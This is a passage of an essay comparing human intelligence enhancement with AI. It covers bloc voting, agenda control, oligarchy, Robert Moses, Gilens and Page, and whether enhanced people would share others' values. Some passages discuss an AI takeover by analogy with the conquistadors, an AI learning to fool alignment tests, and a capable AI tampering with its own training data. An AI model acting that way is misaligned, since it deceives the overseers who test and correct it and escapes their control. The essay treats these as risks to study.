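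Another possibility is that extra ability brings little power within the human range but a great deal beyond it. If people differ as little in ability as Yudkowsky's diagram suggests, luck and personality could easily matter more. A much larger gap might still be decisive, as the gap between humans and chimpanzees seems to have been.

Barak and Edelman doubt that a second leap of this kind will happen. They compare humans to a universal computer, which can carry out any computation another computer can if it has enough time and memory. Once a system is universal, its total resources limit it more than the complexity of any single part does. Humans have likewise achieved the most by pooling what they know through language, printing and the internet. In their view, Newton got further than Archimedes because he could build on the work of more people, not because he was more intelligent.

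The comparison leaves out speed, however. Two universal computers can solve the same problems while one takes a second and the other a century, and that difference could decide who wins a struggle for power. A commenter under Barak and Edelman's essay also objected that a superior strategist needs only one plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to explain why every possible plan would fail.

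### Intelligence and strategic judgement

Wei Dai, who has argued about AI strategy since 2004, thinks intelligence adds surprisingly little to strategic competence, which is roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly. In a comment under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Dai noted that about 11 million people should have an IQ above 145. Tao and almost all the others are not trying to reduce the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. Ten years ago they might not have thought about AI, but Dai no longer finds that explanation plausible. Dai also points to how long it took anyone to write down some very obvious strategic arguments. If Dai is right, making people more intelligent would do little to improve humanity's poor strategic judgement, and could create more and harder problems.

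Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote the essay, replied that strategic competence resembles other rare abilities, such as solving deep philosophical problems, organising large groups and understanding how other people think. Each requires high intelligence along with other traits that nobody has clearly identified. A higher IQ still allows people with those traits to achieve much more. Great intelligence and hard work can partly make up for a lack of them, though inefficiently. If Benson-Tilsen is right, raising everyone's IQ would make a few people much better strategists and most people only slightly better.

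Dai's evidence also has simpler explanations. Many of the 11 million may have heard the arguments about AI and disagreed with them, or may care more about their own work. Neither would show that they are bad at pursuing their own aims. Reducing a risk to everyone also brings little personal reward, so people who neglect it might still be very good at gaining power for themselves.

A commenter on Dai's post *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI* applies similar reasoning to high office, arguing that millions of people are more intelligent than Donald Trump or Sam Altman but do not run the United States or OpenAI. The commenter thinks there are structural reasons for this, which would still apply if thousands of "super-geniuses" appeared. Presumably one reason is that voters and company boards choose leaders for much besides intelligence.

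The same commenter believes that existing geniuses have done more to bring dangerous AI closer than to make AI safe. Inventors can change everyone's future without holding any office, so studies of politicians and chief executives miss this influence. *HIA and X-risk part 2* illustrates the danger with a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. Similarly, people who become more intelligent but no wiser could do serious harm without controlling an institution, which is a different danger from the one in the second premise.

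### People outside the observed range

The Swedish results are most useful for estimating the effects of small enhancements, which would leave most people within the range that the military tested. Embryo selection might raise ability by about half a standard deviation. In the simple model of how companies choose their leaders, this would raise an average man's chance of running a large company from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 9,000, if ability itself causes the advantage.

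If the same relationship held much further up, someone 5 standard deviations above the mean would have about a 1 in 170 chance of running a large company, much higher than an average person's. But the test doesn't distinguish between people above an IQ of about 126, so the data can't show whether the relationship holds that far up. The real chance could be lower if the value of ability levels off, as Barak and Edelman expect, or much higher if a large enough gap in ability lets people win in ways that nobody can now.

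The power each person gained would also depend on how many such people there were. Today a person of very high ability competes mostly against people with much less. After widespread enhancement, many candidates for the same few positions would be equally able, so each would have less of an advantage. The Swedish men also pursued their careers separately and under rules that others enforced. If several very capable people worked together, they might gain control of an institution without any of them leading it.

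## How a small group can steer a large institution

The simplest way for a small group to steer an institution is to vote as a bloc. In 1946 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose calculated that a bloc making up a very small share of the electorate can get its way if everyone else votes at random, though in most real elections other voters don't vote at random.

### Voting as a bloc

Suppose that *b* people always vote the same way, while *n* others each toss a fair coin. Count every yes as +1 and every no as −1. The others' votes then add up to zero on average. Each vote has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent votes add up, so the total has a standard deviation of √*n*. When *n* is large, the total follows a bell curve. A bloc that votes yes wins unless the others' total falls below −*b*, so

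*probability of winning ≈ Φ(b/√n)*

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve below the point *x* standard deviations above the mean.

With a million other voters, √*n* is 1,000. A bloc of 1,000 wins 84% of the time, and a bloc of 2,000 wins 98% of the time, although it makes up only 0.2% of the electorate. The coin-tossers mostly cancel each other out, and the bloc only has to outnumber the margin that remains. People who stay at home don't count towards *n*, so if only 10,000 of the million voted, a bloc of 200 would win 98% of the time.

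Voters don't decide independently, because a recession or a scandal moves many of them in the same direction at once. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption of independence against election results. If votes were independent, a state with 100 times as many voters as another would have a winning margin one tenth as large, as a percentage of the vote. In American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the margin was about half as large, according to the curve that best fits the data. The relationship between the number of voters and the margin was similarly weak in elections to Congress, American state legislatures and European parliaments.

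Gelman and colleagues then removed the national swing from each presidential election and randomly assigned the 435 congressional districts to states. In these artificial elections, margins shrank almost exactly as they would if people voted independently. This is good evidence that Penrose's result fails because of shared swings.

A shared swing in the other voters' opinions removes most of a small bloc's influence in a large electorate. Suppose that the other voters' average support for the bloc's side varies from one vote to the next, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Among a million voters, the margin then varies by about 100,000 votes instead of 1,000, and a bloc of 1,000 wins only 50.4% of the time. The table shows how large a bloc has to be to win 98% of the time.

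| Other voters | Bloc needed if the others toss coins | Bloc needed if they also share a 5-point swing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 100 million | 20,000 | 20 million |

In a body of about 100 people, the swing makes little difference. Penrose's result is therefore a poor guide to national elections but a reasonable one to committees, boards and small professional societies, at least on questions that don't split the other members into fixed factions.

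Voters may also imitate each other. Kirsch (2007), in *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, analyses a model in which people tend to vote as the majority does. While this tendency is weak, typical margins still grow with the square root of the number of voters, as in Penrose's model. Once the tendency passes a threshold, margins grow in proportion to the number of voters, and a small bloc loses its advantage.

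A small group might do better by influencing the swing than by voting together. Kirsch lists possible sources of a common bias among voters, including religion, tradition, shared economic interests and one person's influence over the media. If a newspaper owner made each of a million voters one percentage point more likely to vote yes, the expected margin would change by 20,000 votes. This would have the same effect as controlling a bloc of 20,000 voters, but with 5-point swings the owner's side would still win only 58% of the time.

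Blocs can also form inside other blocs. In a parliament of 101 members, 51 can decide everything if they agree to vote together. If they settle their common position by majority vote, 26 of them can decide it. If those 26 make the same agreement among themselves, 14 of them can control the parliament. The arrangement lasts only as long as the outvoted members keep their promise to vote with their bloc, and on an important question they have a strong reason to break it.

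### Control of the agenda

A chair can sometimes decide the result of a fair vote by choosing its order. Suppose three committee members rank three proposals as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

In the three-member committee, members 1 and 3 prefer proposal A to B, members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and members 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, so whichever proposal the committee adopts, two members would prefer another.

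*Complexities of Majority Voting* covers cycles of this kind and the parliamentary practice of voting on proposals two at a time. If the committee votes on B against C first, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A against C, C wins and then loses to B. If it starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. As long as everyone votes honestly, the proposal that enters last always wins, so a chair who sets the order can get any of the three proposals passed without casting a vote.

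Members who think ahead can defeat this plan. Suppose member 1 is in the chair and saves A for last. Member 2, who likes A least, can see that A would beat B in the second round but lose to C. Member 2 therefore votes for C in the first round, and C, the chair's least favourite option, wins. A chair who expects such tactics should put B last instead, because the same tactics then make A win.

Cycles are not very common. If three people rank three proposals at random, a cycle occurs one time in 18 on average. There are no cycles if everyone ranks the proposals by their distance from a preferred point on a single scale, such as how much to spend. When one proposal would beat each of the others head to head, it wins whatever the order of the votes, provided people vote honestly. A chair who opposes it then has the best chance of stopping it by keeping it off the agenda, which also works when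 there is a cycle. Most committees limit this power by letting members propose items or replace the chair.

### Why the few organise and the many defer

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a common interest often defeat much larger ones. Suppose a campaign would cost *C* and bring a group a total benefit of *V*. A member who receives a fraction *F* of the benefit has a selfish reason to pay for the whole campaign if

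*F × V > C*

In a large group, *F* is usually tiny. Everyone wants the campaign to succeed, but each person does better by letting someone else pay for it.

A tariff might earn ten producers $1 million each and cost ten million consumers $2 each. The consumers would lose $20 million, twice as much as the producers gain. But any one of the producers could pay for a $200,000 lobbying campaign and still profit, while no consumer would spend a day fighting over $2. Olson thought that large groups usually overcome this problem by force, as when a union makes membership a condition of employment, or by offering members something that others can't get, such as cheap insurance.

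Olson's theory works best for narrow material interests. Millions of people vote, march and give money to causes even though one person's contribution makes almost no difference, partly because they think it is right. Bashir (2015) also cites an earlier finding that large membership organisations are largely responsible for bringing US social welfare policy closer to what people on low and middle incomes want.

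Organising a large group creates another problem, because somebody has to run the organisation. The sociologist Robert Michels had belonged to the German Social Democratic Party, which was committed to equality and democracy. In *Political Parties* (1911), he argued that a few leaders nevertheless controlled the party, and that the same would happen in any large organisation. He called this the iron law of oligarchy.

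Michels argued that thousands of party members can't meet every day to negotiate, manage money or answer a government's proposals, so they appoint full-time officials to do it. These officials learn the law, the accounts and the rules of parliamentary debate, and they run the party's newspapers. Ordinary members have jobs and little time, so the difference in knowledge grows every year. Eventually the members can't judge their leaders' decisions, and they can't easily replace them because nobody else knows how to do the work. A leader can then win almost any argument by threatening to resign. The officials also come to depend on the organisation for their living, which gives them a reason to protect it even at the expense of its original aims.

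The law has at least one famous exception. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes a North American printers' union in which two permanent parties regularly voted each other out of office. Printers were well educated and often spent their free time together, so many of them had political skills and contacts that didn't depend on the leaders. Officials who lost could return to a well-paid trade, so they had less reason to cling to office. Dependence on leaders seems to be a strong tendency rather than a law, and it weakens when members can judge the work for themselves.

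That condition matters a great deal for the parity argument. The officials in Michels's account knew more than the members mainly because they had spent years in the job, and a member of ordinary ability could have learned the same things. If the leaders' advantage came from much greater ability, members might never catch up, however much time they had. Educated printers could supervise their own officials, but they might not be able to supervise people whose reasoning none of them could follow.

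The other mechanisms depend less on ability. A bloc of ordinary partisans wins as often as a bloc of geniuses of the same size, and Olson's producers need only a large stake and a way to communicate. Controlling an agenda mainly requires holding the right office, though predicting what people will do also helps, as the case of the chair who misjudged member 2 shows. Exceptional ability would be most useful for inventing new mechanisms, or for combining old ones in ways that opponents notice too late.

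### Robert Moses

Robert Moses, who never won an election, decided where New York built many of its parks, roads and bridges between 1924 and 1968. He had degrees from Yale and Oxford and a doctorate from Columbia. Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974) attributes much of his power to an exceptional talent for writing laws. In 1924 Moses drafted the law that created a park commission for Long Island, and then became the commission's president. The law let the commission take land by "appropriation". Most legislators didn't realize that an obscure 1884 law had defined the word to let officials take possession of private land first and argue about payment afterwards.

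The Triborough Bridge Authority became a much larger source of power for Moses. It was a public corporation that sold bonds to build a bridge and used the tolls to repay them. Legislators expected it to close once it had paid its debts. In 1937 Moses, by then its chairman, drafted amendments that let it keep issuing new bonds, so it never had to close. The bonds were contracts that included the authority's powers, and the US Constitution forbids states to weaken contracts. Legislators who regretted the law therefore could not simply repeal it.

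The tolls provided money that no legislature had to approve. Moses used it to give contracts, legal fees and insurance business to people with political influence, so banks, unions and party officials had reasons to support his next project. He also made elected politicians depend on his staff, much as Michels would have predicted. During the Depression the federal government wanted to pay for public works quickly, and Moses had engineers with finished plans when most cities had none. At one point he held twelve public posts, and mayors and governors usually gave in when he threatened to resign.

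Caro estimates that the highways forced 250,000 people out of their homes. They had very few ways to object, because the official who made the decisions didn't need their votes.

Others sometimes stopped Moses. In 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt's administration blocked a bridge from Brooklyn to Manhattan on the grounds that an enemy could bomb it and trap ships in the navy yard. In 1962 Governor Nelson Rockefeller surprised Moses by accepting one of his threatened resignations. Six years later Rockefeller merged the Triborough authority into a new transport agency, which removed Moses from power after more than forty years. The bondholders could have fought the merger in court, but Chase Manhattan, the bank that represented them, was run by the governor's brother David, and it settled the case.

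Robert Moses's career shows that an able person can turn a minor office into lasting control that is hard to undo. But Moses is remembered because he succeeded, and his case doesn't show how many equally clever officials tried something similar and failed. He also needed a governor, Al Smith, to give him his first opportunity. Later historians, including Kenneth Jackson, have argued that Robert Caro's biography exaggerates how much difference Moses made, since other American cities built highways through poor neighbourhoods in the same years without anyone like him.

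### The conquistadors as precedents

Small groups have also taken control of whole societies by force. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, uses three conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1507 and 1515, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

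In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses these cases to argue against a model of military takeover that he considers simplistic. In that model, a force can't take over the world unless it starts with more power than everyone else combined or grows much faster than they do. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the Spanish, but Kokotajlo tries to identify what advantage the Spanish had.

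The Spanish and Portuguese succeeded partly because they had better weapons. The Spanish had steel, horses and guns, though their enemies could still kill them and their gunpowder was limited. The Portuguese had an even smaller technological lead over their rivals. Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. They would have known the country far better than he did, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He thinks they would have lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the Europeans had gained from experience. Portugal had been taking ports along the African coast for about a century. Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the Incas had never dealt with invaders like these.

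The most common objection is that the Spanish won mainly because of disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population, including the emperor. An epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca emperor a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his death set off a civil war between two of his sons. Kokotajlo replies that disease gave Albuquerque no such help, and that even if it had reduced the American empires' strength by 90%, the Spanish would still have been hugely outnumbered. Critics answer that a society that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, and that its remaining numbers are then of little use.

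The 90% figure is too high for the conquests themselves, because most of the population collapse in Mexico and Peru came in the decades afterward. This supports Kokotajlo's argument, but losing an emperor at a critical moment can matter more than the number of deaths. Disease was probably a large advantage in the Americas but not a complete explanation for the conquests.

The objection about local allies is more damaging. By Kokotajlo's own estimate, 98% of Cortés's army consisted of native allies. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for decades. Pizarro recruited peoples whom the Incas had recently conquered, and Albuquerque had local help in taking Goa. In each case, a small group of foreigners joined an existing conflict. Kokotajlo fairly counts the alliances as evidence of diplomatic skill, but they also mean that an army of tens of thousands defeated the Aztecs,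 and Cortés's 500 men ended up in charge.

Another weakness is that the sample includes only successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them survived. Albuquerque himself attacked Aden in 1513 and failed to take it. The three successes show that a small force can sometimes take over a much larger society, but not how often such attempts succeed.

The conquistadors were not necessarily exceptional people. Kokotajlo rejects the idea that they won because each was a brilliant commander, since so many brilliant commanders were unlikely to come from one small corner of Europe at the same time. The conquests are therefore evidence of what a cohesive group with useful experience and somewhat better technology can do against a divided opponent. People with much greater ability might work out for themselves what the Spanish and Portuguese had learned from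 a century of practice.

Kokotajlo has since read several history books on the conquests and says that his overall opinion hasn't changed.

### Elite influence in the United States

Small groups rarely seize modern democracies by force, but a small part of the population may still have far more influence than the rest. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes to US federal policy between 1981 and 2002. It used opinion surveys to estimate what people with average incomes and people at the 90th income percentile wanted. It also recorded which side powerful interest groups took and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

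Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when considered separately. When they put all three groups into one statistical model, the effect of average citizens almost vanished. The estimated coefficient was 0.03 for average citizens, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. News reports concluded that the United States was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page had not used that word for their result.

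Bashir argues that the method can't separate the groups well enough to support this. Affluent and average Americans mostly want the same things: their preferences had a correlation of 0.94 in the surveys, and 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for errors. When two causes move together so closely, a statistical model can easily attribute their combined effect to just one of them. Bashir tested this with simulated data in which average citizens had real influence (a coefficient of about 0.4). In more than 20% of the trials, the method's estimate of that influence was essentially zero.

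The two groups were on opposite sides in only 185 cases, about a tenth of the total, and average citizens got their way in 47% of those. The model explained only 7.4% of the variation in what the government did, so it left out most of what determines policy. Gilens disputed Bashir's simulation in a 2016 reply.

Other studies of the same question also found less inequality. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that when the rich and the middle class disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns looked at issues where one group supported a policy more than the other did. Policy was about what it would have been if politicians had followed the middle class and ignored the affluent, because both groups tended to like the same policies most.

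Counting wins is an imperfect way to measure influence. When average citizens disagreed with the affluent, they were more likely to favor the status quo, and the American system makes any change difficult. They might therefore win nearly half the time even if nobody listened to them. The data are consistent with a moderate advantage for the affluent and are too coarse to rule out a large one on particular issues.

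Even the original result is about people with high incomes rather than exceptional ability, and the richest tenth of Americans includes tens of millions of people. Someone at the 90th percentile had a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Gilens and Page suspected that the truly rich have even more influence, but they couldn't test this with their survey data.

### The first enhanced people

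Enhanced humans might form a group in a way that today's most intelligent people do not. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen worries that a large early cohort could become a fairly cohesive community. The essay lists every reason the author could think of why enhancement might make dangerous AI more likely, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't believe all of them. This one deserves attention because such a community could form without a conspiracy. People of the same age, with the same unusual abilities and perhaps the same unusual kind of parents, could easily become friends and colleagues.

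A cohort of 500 people voting together would be far too small to swing a national election with 100 million voters. But in a scientific society with 1,000 other voting members, it would win almost every vote, even with the 5-point swings in the earlier example. Its members might also hold many of the society's senior posts, and their colleagues would probably defer to them on difficult questions.

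Benson-Tilsen is more concerned about shared mistakes than about a seizure of power. Members of a cohort who thought alike would be less likely to notice each other's errors. A hundred advisers whose errors are independent can correct each other very well. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging their opinions is only about as accurate as averaging those of three independent advisers, though an outsider might still be very impressed to see all hundred agree.

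The rest of society might trust a small group of exceptionally capable people too much because of their ability, and the group might trust themselves too much because they had always been cleverer than the people around them. Benson-Tilsen's example is a cohort that goes into AI research together and wrongly persuades everyone else that the research is safe to continue. Others would find it hard to tell whether such people were mistaken, overconfident or lying. Institutions would then be willingly giving the group a form of control over them.

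The cohort's cohesion would depend partly on how other people treated it. Hostility could push its members together, and Benson-Tilsen suggests that persecution might also make them more selfish or reckless. They would share fewer mistakes if they went into many different fields, but AI companies would have a strong reason to recruit as many of them as possible.

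## Whether exceptionally capable people share other people's values

A small group that steers an institution will do much less harm if its members want roughly what everyone else wants. The third premise of the parity argument is that they may not. Enhanced people don't exist yet, so nobody can observe their motives. Both sides therefore argue from humanity's record so far, and they disagree about how reassuring it is.

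### The case that humans start close to aligned

Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" largely because, as they argue on the If Anyone Builds It website, enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. An AI system can learn to sound like a person while working very differently inside, so its motives are harder to understand than a person's.

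Yudkowsky and Soares's argument covers only modest enhancement. The researchers they have in mind would not become superintelligent, so the argument does not depend on a human mind staying sane and kind as it grows a million times larger. They accept that a weaker alignment problem would remain. People who work on behalf of others also have their own interests, and a conflict between the two matters far more when the job is to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares call the fear of a power grab reasonable in that setting.

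*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, argues more generally that a slightly modified person who grows up in a slightly modified society should have good values. It assumes that people who grow up in today's societies mostly have good values, and that a small change to a being generally makes only a small change in its values. An AI system differs much more from us, both in how it is built and in how it learns. The reply compares enhancement to taking a linear algebra course or having one gene changed, and AI to replacing yourself with a new mind trained from scratch.

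The argument's weak point is how small the modification has to be. Half a standard deviation of intelligence is clearly a small change, since siblings often differ by more, but five standard deviations may not be. Similar brains also produce very different people. Stalin had the same brain architecture as people who donate a kidney to a stranger. If the argument works, it shows that enhanced people would vary about as much as we do, which is more reassuring about a population of millions than about a committee of five.

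Upbringing and circumstances give further reasons for optimism. Enhanced people would grow up in many families and nations, so they would have unenhanced parents, friends and colleagues. According to the reply to Millidge, short chains of affection would connect most people to most others. Enhanced people would need the same air, food and climate as everyone else, so they would have little reason to make the planet unlivable. A law against cheating a genius's unenhanced parents out of their property would also protect other unenhanced people, such as the Amish. Most people already think it is very wrong to kill or rob others, including strangers.

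Personal ties are real, but they have often failed to protect outsiders. Slave owners loved their children, and many also had personal relationships with people they enslaved. Affection also weakens with distance, so people may feel very little for a friend of a friend of a friend. The argument from shared laws and a shared environment is stronger, because these protect people even from those who feel nothing for them, though only while the most capable group still depends on the same laws and environment.

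### Millidge's case against

Millidge argues that humans are already the worst case that AI researchers worry about. Humans want power, pleasure, status and their own survival, often at other people's expense. Clever sociopaths, and sometimes ordinary people, can plan a betrayal or a coup while behaving well in front of anyone who might stop them. Wealth and power also tend to make people worse over time. Whether an AI system will develop such motives is an open question, but we know that humans have them.

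The rest of the argument is about control. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before answering, and their developers can read it. Researchers can also partly decode a system's internal numbers without the system being able to detect this. Brain scans recover only crude information about a person's thoughts, and people know when they are being scanned.

Developers can pause an AI system, restore a copy saved before the trouble began and retrain it, but nobody can return a 25-year-old to the age of 12 and start again. Millidge asks what a society would do if a tenth of its enhanced people turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. It could imprison them for life, execute them or try to forcibly re-educate them, and Millidge thinks all of these lead quickly towards dystopia.

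Experiments on people are also much slower. A laboratory can train many AI systems, change one thing in each and compare the results within weeks or months. To learn how a set of genes affects adult character, researchers would have to create children and wait about 20 years, so five rounds would take a century. Studies of living people can't replace these experiments, because hardly anyone alive is as extreme as the people the programme would produce.

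Finally, once developers have a well-aligned AI system, they can copy it exactly, whereas a good person's clone would turn out somewhat different even if raised in a similar home. Millidge concludes that society would have to align every enhanced person separately.

But variation also offers protection. Suppose any new mind has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If a company runs 100 copies of one AI system, there is a 10% chance that all 100 are dangerous. Among 100 people who vary independently, about ten will be dangerous, but there is practically no chance that most of them are. A commenter on the reply to Millidge similarly argues that if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, the other 99% could deal with them. The commenter adds that even psychopaths don't want an AI to kill them, so they have a reason to cooperate on that problem.

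The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a programme that selected everyone with the same predictor could give everyone the same flaw. For example, the same commenter notes that if many people in the original study had cheated on their intelligence tests, a predictor based on their scores would partly select for a willingness to cheat.

Millidge also rejects the idea that humans have special access to good values. The morals that people most want an AI to have are largely cultural and passed on through language, so a language model can learn them too. Human values also change over time. Our values would appall most past societies, and Millidge sees no reason why enhanced people's values would drift any less from ours.

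Time is the only advantage that Millidge grants to enhancement. The technology is decades away, and the birth of the first cohort would give another 10 to 20 years' warning. By then, neuroscientists might have better ways to read and edit brains. But if they understood brains that well, they could probably build an artificial one, and the enhanced people would no longer be needed.

### Whether access to a mind makes it safe

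Developers have far more access to an AI system than anyone has to a human mind, but this makes AI safer only if they can use that access to find and correct bad motives. Developers can keep retraining a system until its misalignment seems to disappear, but Millidge admits that the system may have learned to fool the test instead of acquiring good motives. Millidge thinks people's control over today's AI is probably far from sufficient.

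How much retraining helps depends on how many misaligned versions the test misses. Suppose 20% of the versions a developer trains are misaligned, and the developer keeps training new ones until one passes. If the test passes every aligned version and one in ten misaligned ones, the version that passes has about a 2% chance of being misaligned. If the test passes half of the misaligned versions, the chance is 11%. If training also teaches the system to recognise the test, the chance could be higher still.

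The ease of changing and copying AI systems can also be a danger. The commenter who expects other enhanced people to deal with the psychopaths doesn't expect other AI systems to deal with a dangerous one, because a system built by one careless project could overtake everyone while the careful projects are still doing their research. The commenter also worries that a capable system might tamper with its own training data, which would undermine the control that Millidge counts as an advantage.

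A language model can learn from text what people consider wrong without that knowledge guiding what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this of AI that developers train to sound friendly. The same is true of some people, such as a good con artist, who understands well what others think is fair but cheats them anyway.

Millidge concludes that if people can't align an AI system they designed and can edit, copy and restart, they have no hope of aligning enhanced humans. This follows only if enhanced humans start at least as far from good values as AI does. If they start much closer, they need less correction, so worse tools might be enough.

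### The argument over "superbabies"

Commenters on *How to Make Superbabies* had a similar argument in 2025. One critic said the plan resembled AI development because people were rushing to solve the easy problem of making minds more capable and hoping to work on alignment later. A defender of gene editing replied that edited children would still feel fear, love, empathy and guilt, would depend on their parents' care, and could come to share values with other people through conversation.

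The critic replied that humans with all these emotions had driven many other species to extinction, and named Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud, as a clever person who had done harm. History's worst rulers often believed they were superior to their victims. Edited people might really be superior, at least in intelligence, and the critic expected this to make such attitudes worse.

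In response, the defender estimated that 99% of people are either beneficent or neutral, meaning that they don't actively harm others even when they could, but admitted that this number was not rigorous. A third commenter thought the wars and genocides of the twentieth century easily refuted the estimate, and guessed that at least 20% of Americans would support efforts to harm people the commenter cared about, for example by voting for politicians who promised to do so.

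The two estimates measure different things, so both could be roughly right. Someone who would never hit a neighbour may still vote for a government that deports the neighbour. Wars and genocides require a few people to give orders and many others to obey, but most participants don't have to be cruel. The share of people who are personally harmless is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a harmful person is in charge.

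The critic then questioned whether the people around us are as kind as they seem. AI researchers don't trust an AI system just because it behaves well while they can switch it off. They want to know what it would do with a lot of power and little accountability. Most people have never been in that position, so they may behave well only because they couldn't get away with behaving badly. If gene editing gave a few people much more power than everyone else, we would see whether they still behaved well.

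This is the critic's best argument, because it explains why everyday experience of other people is poor evidence of how they would use unaccountable power. But it doesn't show that most people would use it badly. We have rarely seen people hold such power, so we should look at those who have. Absolute rulers are one source of evidence, though they are an unusual group who mostly fought for power or inherited it. Experiments on power and generosity avoid that problem but involve much smaller stakes.

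The defender replied that even if some edited people were bad, one person could not cause a disaster on the scale of an AI killing everyone. In the defender's view, an ambitious, disagreeable person with an IQ of 160 might build a large company, but raising that person's IQ to 195 would not let them end the world alone. The defender conceded that people working together, as in the large AI companies, could be extremely dangerous, but did not attribute this danger to excessive intelligence.

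The critic asked what would happen if the edited children became friends and acted together, since their intelligence would then magnify the ordinary problems that people cause one another. The defender had no direct answer but agreed that the risk deserved attention. Because of the danger from AI, the defender still wanted to develop the technology as fast as safety allowed. The critic wanted no one to go ahead until a careful forecaster had published separate estimates of the chance of catastrophe from enhanced humans and from AI.

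The defender's claim about scale is strong for one person acting alone with today's technology. It is weaker for someone who commands an organisation, as Robert Moses's career shows on a much smaller scale. It also assumes that no technology will let one person do what now takes thousands.

### A few malevolent people

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that a small minority of malevolent people, meaning those with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits, could matter more than the other 99%. They argue that dictators with such traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. In the future, a malevolent person who controlled advanced technology could threaten humanity's survival or cause suffering on an enormous scale.

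Selection for power can greatly raise the share of malevolent people among leaders. Suppose that 1% of people are malevolent and that each of them is ten times as likely as anyone else to reach the top. The share of leaders who are malevolent is then

*(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99) ≈ 9%*

If ten such leaders are chosen independently, the chance that at least one is malevolent is about 62%. The tenfold advantage is only an illustration, and nobody has measured it well. But the calculation shows how the critic can be right to worry about those who gain power even if the defender is right about 99% of people.

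The danger from one malevolent member depends largely on whether that person can act alone. In a group that decides by majority vote, one or two such people will usually be outvoted. If each member can separately use a dangerous technology, one malevolent member can use it even if all the others object.

Althaus and Baumann's argument does not require malevolent people to be especially intelligent. In the superbabies discussion, another commenter pointed out that Hitler was no genius, and that the most evil people in history were generally not the most intelligent. The commenter expected a clever child to see more easily why cruelty is irrational. But a cruel person may not be making any mistake in reasoning, as the orthogonality thesis would predict. The historical pattern may also have a simpler explanation. Very few people are extremely intelligent and very few become dictators, so we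 should not expect many extremely intelligent dictators.

Althaus and Baumann suggest developing tests of malevolence that people can't cheat, and using them to screen heads of government and chief executives. They think it could be particularly important to select against psychopathic and sadistic tendencies when genetically enhancing people for intelligence. This second proposal partly answers Millidge, because it would use the same technology to improve character as well as ability.

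The effect of such selection would probably be modest at first. Researchers find it harder to predict personality than test scores from DNA. If a predictor had a correlation of 0.1 with malevolent traits, choosing the best of ten embryos would lower those traits by 1.54 × 0.1 × 0.71, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Parents would hardly notice this difference in one child. But if we call the most extreme 1% of a bell curve malevolent, the shift would cut that share by a quarter, to about 0.75%. If selecting for something else accidentally raised those traits by the same amount, the share would grow to about 1.3%.

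Researchers would need honest data to build a good predictor, and malevolent people have a strong reason to lie on a questionnaire. Parents might not cooperate either. One commenter on *How to Make Superbabies* thought that enhanced people would need at least five standard deviations more empathy than usual and ten less sadism, but that parents would not want children who made them feel like bad people. Someone replied that more intelligent people don't seem to be more sadistic, so there is no reason to demand such extreme changes. If that is true, a programme could start with ordinary levels of kindness and try not to lower them.

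### Good people with unlimited power

Even people without malice might want very different things if nothing limited what they could do. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this possibility by asking whether a common argument for worrying about AI also applies to humans.

The argument about AI is that value is fragile. Yudkowsky imagines a future that preserves almost everything people care about but leaves out boredom. Its inhabitants might repeat one perfect experience forever, which he thinks would make the future worthless. An AI with slightly wrong values could seem fine in ordinary situations, because most value systems agree about those. But if it gained enough power to rearrange the whole world, it would find options nobody had considered when judging its values, and the one it preferred might be worthless to us. The standard example is an AI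 that turns everything into paperclips.

Carlsmith points out that some humans have the values Yudkowsky describes as disastrous. Several of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with pleasant experiences in a simulated world. Utilitarians who want to maximise happiness may live much like those who care only about preventing suffering, and give to the same charities. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with happiness, while the second might prefer an empty universe. Carlsmith borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then separate towards opposite ends of the map.

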